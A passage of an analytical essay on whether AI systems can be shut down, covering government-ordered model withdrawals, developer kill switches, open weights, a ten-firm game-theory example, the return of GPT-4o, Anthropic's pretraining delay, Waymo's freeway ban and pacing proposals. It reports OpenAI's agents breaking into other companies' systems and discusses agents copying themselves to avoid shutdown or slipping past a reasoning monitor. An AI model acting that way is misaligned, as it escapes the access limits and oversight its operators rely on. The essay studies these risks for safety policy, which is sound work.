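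Officials would also have to identify what they were trying to stop. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to do was find out who or what was responsible. A country that gets this wrong could shut down the wrong data centres or blame a rival government for an attack that no government carried out.

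### Known data centres and known incidents

Most of these difficulties would arise only in situations that haven't occurred. Developers run the leading closed models on their own machines or on those of a few large cloud companies. These companies know where the hardware is, and they can stop a model without a court order.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to act. One company could stop every instance of both models, however many were running. Access was back worldwide by July 1, after Anthropic had trained a new safeguard.

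The government had no law about stopping AI, so it used export controls, and Anthropic complied while objecting to the decision. The legal gaps that Perez and Colgan and colleagues describe may therefore matter little as long as developers cooperate and hold the only copies of their models. Both conditions largely hold for the leading closed models today.

The agents in known incidents have also stopped. In July 2026, Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents without knowing where they came from, although the attack had mostly died down by then. A victim can defend itself before anyone has identified the attacker. But locking the agents out of one company left them free to continue elsewhere, and OpenAI took another four days to trace the activity to its own systems.

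OpenAI has since changed how it responds to incidents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI system monitoring other models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. Shutting a system down without waiting for a human decision would give it less time to copy itself. It would also make the monitor a shared point of failure, because an agent that got past it might face no other check for some time. The forum post *Can't we just unplug it?* calls faster shutdown a "minor palliative" when a system's abilities grow quickly and people notice too late.

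The record of known incidents is biased because it leaves out any agent that is still running undetected. The known incidents were also fairly easy to stop. OpenAI's agents broke into other people's systems, but their own model ran on OpenAI's hardware, so the company could end them all once it knew about them. The incident is good evidence that a developer can stop agents on its own machines, but it doesn't show whether a developer could stop copies on machines it doesn't control.

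Once a model's weights are public, its developer permanently loses the ability to shut down every copy. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, withdrawing the model would have left every downloaded copy working. As long as the best open models stay within a year of the best closed ones, an ability that one company can switch off in 90 minutes may be in an open model on thousands of other people's computers a year later. Many of those people will have paying customers and no reason to delete the model.

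## Whether people would stop a system they depend on

People who run a downloaded model for paying customers know how to shut it down but would rather not. Such refusal can keep a system running even if the system never resists and everyone knows where the hardware is. Sometimes people refuse because they want to keep the system. At other times they would all prefer it stopped, but whoever stops first loses out.

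### Ten firms

Suppose ten firms each have an AI system. Running a system earns its owner 10 but harms each of the ten firms by 2, perhaps through pollution or a share of the risk of an accident. Each firm gains 10 − 2 = 8 by running its system, whatever the others do. But if all ten run their systems, each firm ends up with 10 − 20 = −10, whereas each would have 0 if they all stopped.

| Firms that stop | Result for a firm that stops | Result for a firm that runs |
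|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −10 |
| 1 | −18 | −8 |
| 5 | −10 | 0 |
| 6 | −8 | 2 |
| 9 | −2 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

A firm that stops alone goes from −10 to −18. If six of the ten firms stop together, each gets −8, which is better than −10, so a joint stop doesn't need all ten. But any of the six would gain 8 by breaking the agreement, and the four that never joined do better than the six. The agreement therefore needs a way to catch firms that break it and a penalty of more than 8.

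The example assumes that the firms agree about the harm. If each system costs every firm 0.5 instead of 2, each firm gets 10 − 5 = 5 when all of them run, and nobody wants a joint stop. A joint stop benefits the firms only if the cost is above 1. If one firm puts the cost at 0.5 and another puts it at 2, both will keep running their systems, but only the second will want a joint stop.

The example also assumes that stopping is free. Suppose the firms have dismissed the people who used to do the work, so that stopping now costs each firm 12 in lost business. A joint stop would leave each firm with −12, which is worse than the −10 from carrying on. An agreement to stop would once have helped every firm, but it no longer does, even though the harm is unchanged. Better enforcement can't solve this problem, because it comes from the firms' dependence on the system. Such dependence is one way gradual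 disempowerment could become hard to reverse.

### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, the change also broke some carefully built workflows, and several people announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions.

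OpenAI launched GPT-5 on a Thursday, and by Sunday Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said GPT-4o would come back. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported its return the following week. Roytburg's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (2025) reports that Altman later admitted the company had botched the launch.

GPT-4o contributed to this only by talking to people in a way they liked. When a company trains its models to please users, it also makes those models harder to withdraw.

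The case is weaker evidence about dangerous systems. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so it gave up very little by restoring it. A company that had found a serious hazard in the model would have had a much stronger reason to hold out. Users' attachment also only delayed the withdrawal. OpenAI retired the model in early 2026 despite a second round of protests, which included thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live podcast with Altman (Fortune, 2026). Altman had promised plenty of notice before any second withdrawal, according to VentureBeat, and users had had about six months to get used to other models.

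The ten-firm example doesn't describe this case well, because the users who protested wanted GPT-4o and would have voted against a joint stop as readily as they opposed OpenAI's. Competition mattered only because they could pay another company instead.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks comes closer to a firm stopping alone. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

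The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled how long Anthropic's delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its research.

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would have a larger effect if the company kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay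 is limited because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

Two to three days is a fair measure of how much later dangerous AI would arrive, but Amodei wanted the six weeks for safety work, and Anthropic still gets all six. How much that helps depends on how the company uses them. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety.

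In the ten-firm example, a firm that stops alone loses heavily. But Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. This is poor evidence that investors reward restraint. The shares had dipped below $83 the week before, so they must have already recovered to about $91.50 before the news. And if the delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, investors had little reason to sell.

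*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests that restraint might help a company recruit. Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies take more interest in the practice. In the ten-firm example, this recruiting advantage would be a bonus for stopping, and a firm would stop alone if the bonus were worth more than 8. Amodei calls such effects very strong, but he also asks for legislation, which suggests that he doesn't expect them to be enough for a large slowdown.

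### Waymo's freeway rides

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026. On November 5, three of the cars had driven into a closed stretch of Route 101, and the next day another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the driverless freeway service was "an imminent hazard to public safety".

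Waymo then stopped its freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has set no date for a decision.

Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, after several cars entered closed sections of road (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). It updated the software and resumed the rides at the end of July, after what Barmann (2026) describes in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* as a six-week recall. Three months later, its cars were driving into construction zones again. Waymo decided when to end the first pause, but this time the DMV will decide when it can return to California's freeways.

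Stopping carried some risk to the public. Waymo says its driverless cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, moving passengers into ordinary cars could lead to more injuries. The DMV acted anyway, which shows that a system can lose its permit even when it may be safer than what it replaces.

But few people depended on the freeway service. Waymo offered it in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas, its cars could still use surface streets, and anyone in a hurry could drive or hire a human driver. Waymo is also by far the largest robotaxi company in the United States, so it had less reason than most to fear that a rival would take its customers during a pause. The case shows that a regulator that controls a permit can stop part of a service that people can do without. Stopping a service would be much harder in a city where most residents had given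 up their cars and no longer knew how to drive.

### Borrowed money

Investors can depend on a system they never use. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. These companies' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion.

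Debt makes a pause more dangerous for a company. For example, a data-centre company that takes in $130 million a month and owes its lenders $100 million a month would lose $390 million in revenue if it shut down for three months, and it would still have to pay $300 million. A company funded by shareholders instead would lose the same revenue, but it could wait because it would have no debt payments to miss. Lenders therefore have a reason to oppose even a temporary stop, and so do governments if they fear that defaults would spread.

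Financial exposure to AI is likely to grow. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of it financed from outside the companies, mostly by debt. The Bank warns that the commitments could come under strain if people came to expect less revenue from AI, although it was not writing about shutdowns. A broad, lasting stop would lower those expectations, but stopping a single product usually wouldn't.

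In one week of November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value, but the Bank found little effect on other markets. It expects that a more severe shock could force investors to sell government bonds as well. These figures help in estimating the cost of a broad stop, but not in predicting whether officials would accept it.

### Resisting or choosing

We can name the people who decided to bring GPT-4o back and to keep Anthropic's delay so short, and we can give their reasons, so we shouldn't attribute those decisions to the economy. OpenAI wanted to keep its subscribers, and Anthropic wanted to improve its safety without falling far behind. Competitive pressure didn't settle the matter for Waymo, because the company stopped its freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas even though no order applied there.

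People's separate choices don't show what they would choose together. In the ten-firm example, every firm runs its system, but all ten would vote for a binding stop. ChatGPT users who loved GPT-4o also kept using it, but they would have voted against a binding stop. To tell these situations apart, somebody has to offer a stop that binds everyone, including new firms, and see who accepts.

- If people reject the offer, they want the system to run, or can no longer afford to stop it.
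- If they accept and the systems stop, the obstacle was a lack of coordination.
- If they accept but the systems keep coming back at a loss, and no participant's aims explain it, the economy itself may be resisting, as in the earlier test for a market.

Asking firms what they would do is less informative, because a company can safely promise to stop if its rivals stop, as long as it expects them to refuse. A promise is better evidence if the company lets outsiders check whether it is keeping its word.

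### Whether a joint stop is possible

Some of the companies say they want limits that apply to all of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. When employees of the leading companies signed an open letter in July 2026 about slowing AI development, OpenAI answered that the world may need to slow it at some point, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

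They want to slow down, though, not stop. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. In terms of the example, the two disagree about the size of the harm as well as how to coordinate, and no agreement can be stricter than its members want.

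Any agreement also has to limit something that outsiders can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think developers could game the measure. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and it would presumably score badly on ordinary text.

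Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that each company can use for research on making models more capable. Independent auditors would check how each company divides its computing power, which would make cheating harder. Larsen and Dean expect automated AI research to rapidly accelerate AI progress, and they roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay this by a year. Companies would lose less by joining because they could use the freed computing power to serve more customers.

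Getting enough members may be the hardest part. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down, while Amodei says some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. But Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so China would have to take part. Otherwise Chinese developers would be like the four firms that never join, which do best.

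These proposals would slow the arrival of new models and leave existing ones running. This makes the proposals easier to accept, since no hospital or bank would have to give up anything it already uses, but it also means that a successful agreement would not reduce people's dependence on today's systems. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, customers would get more computing power, and some would use it to replace the staff they would need if they ever had to switch the systems off.
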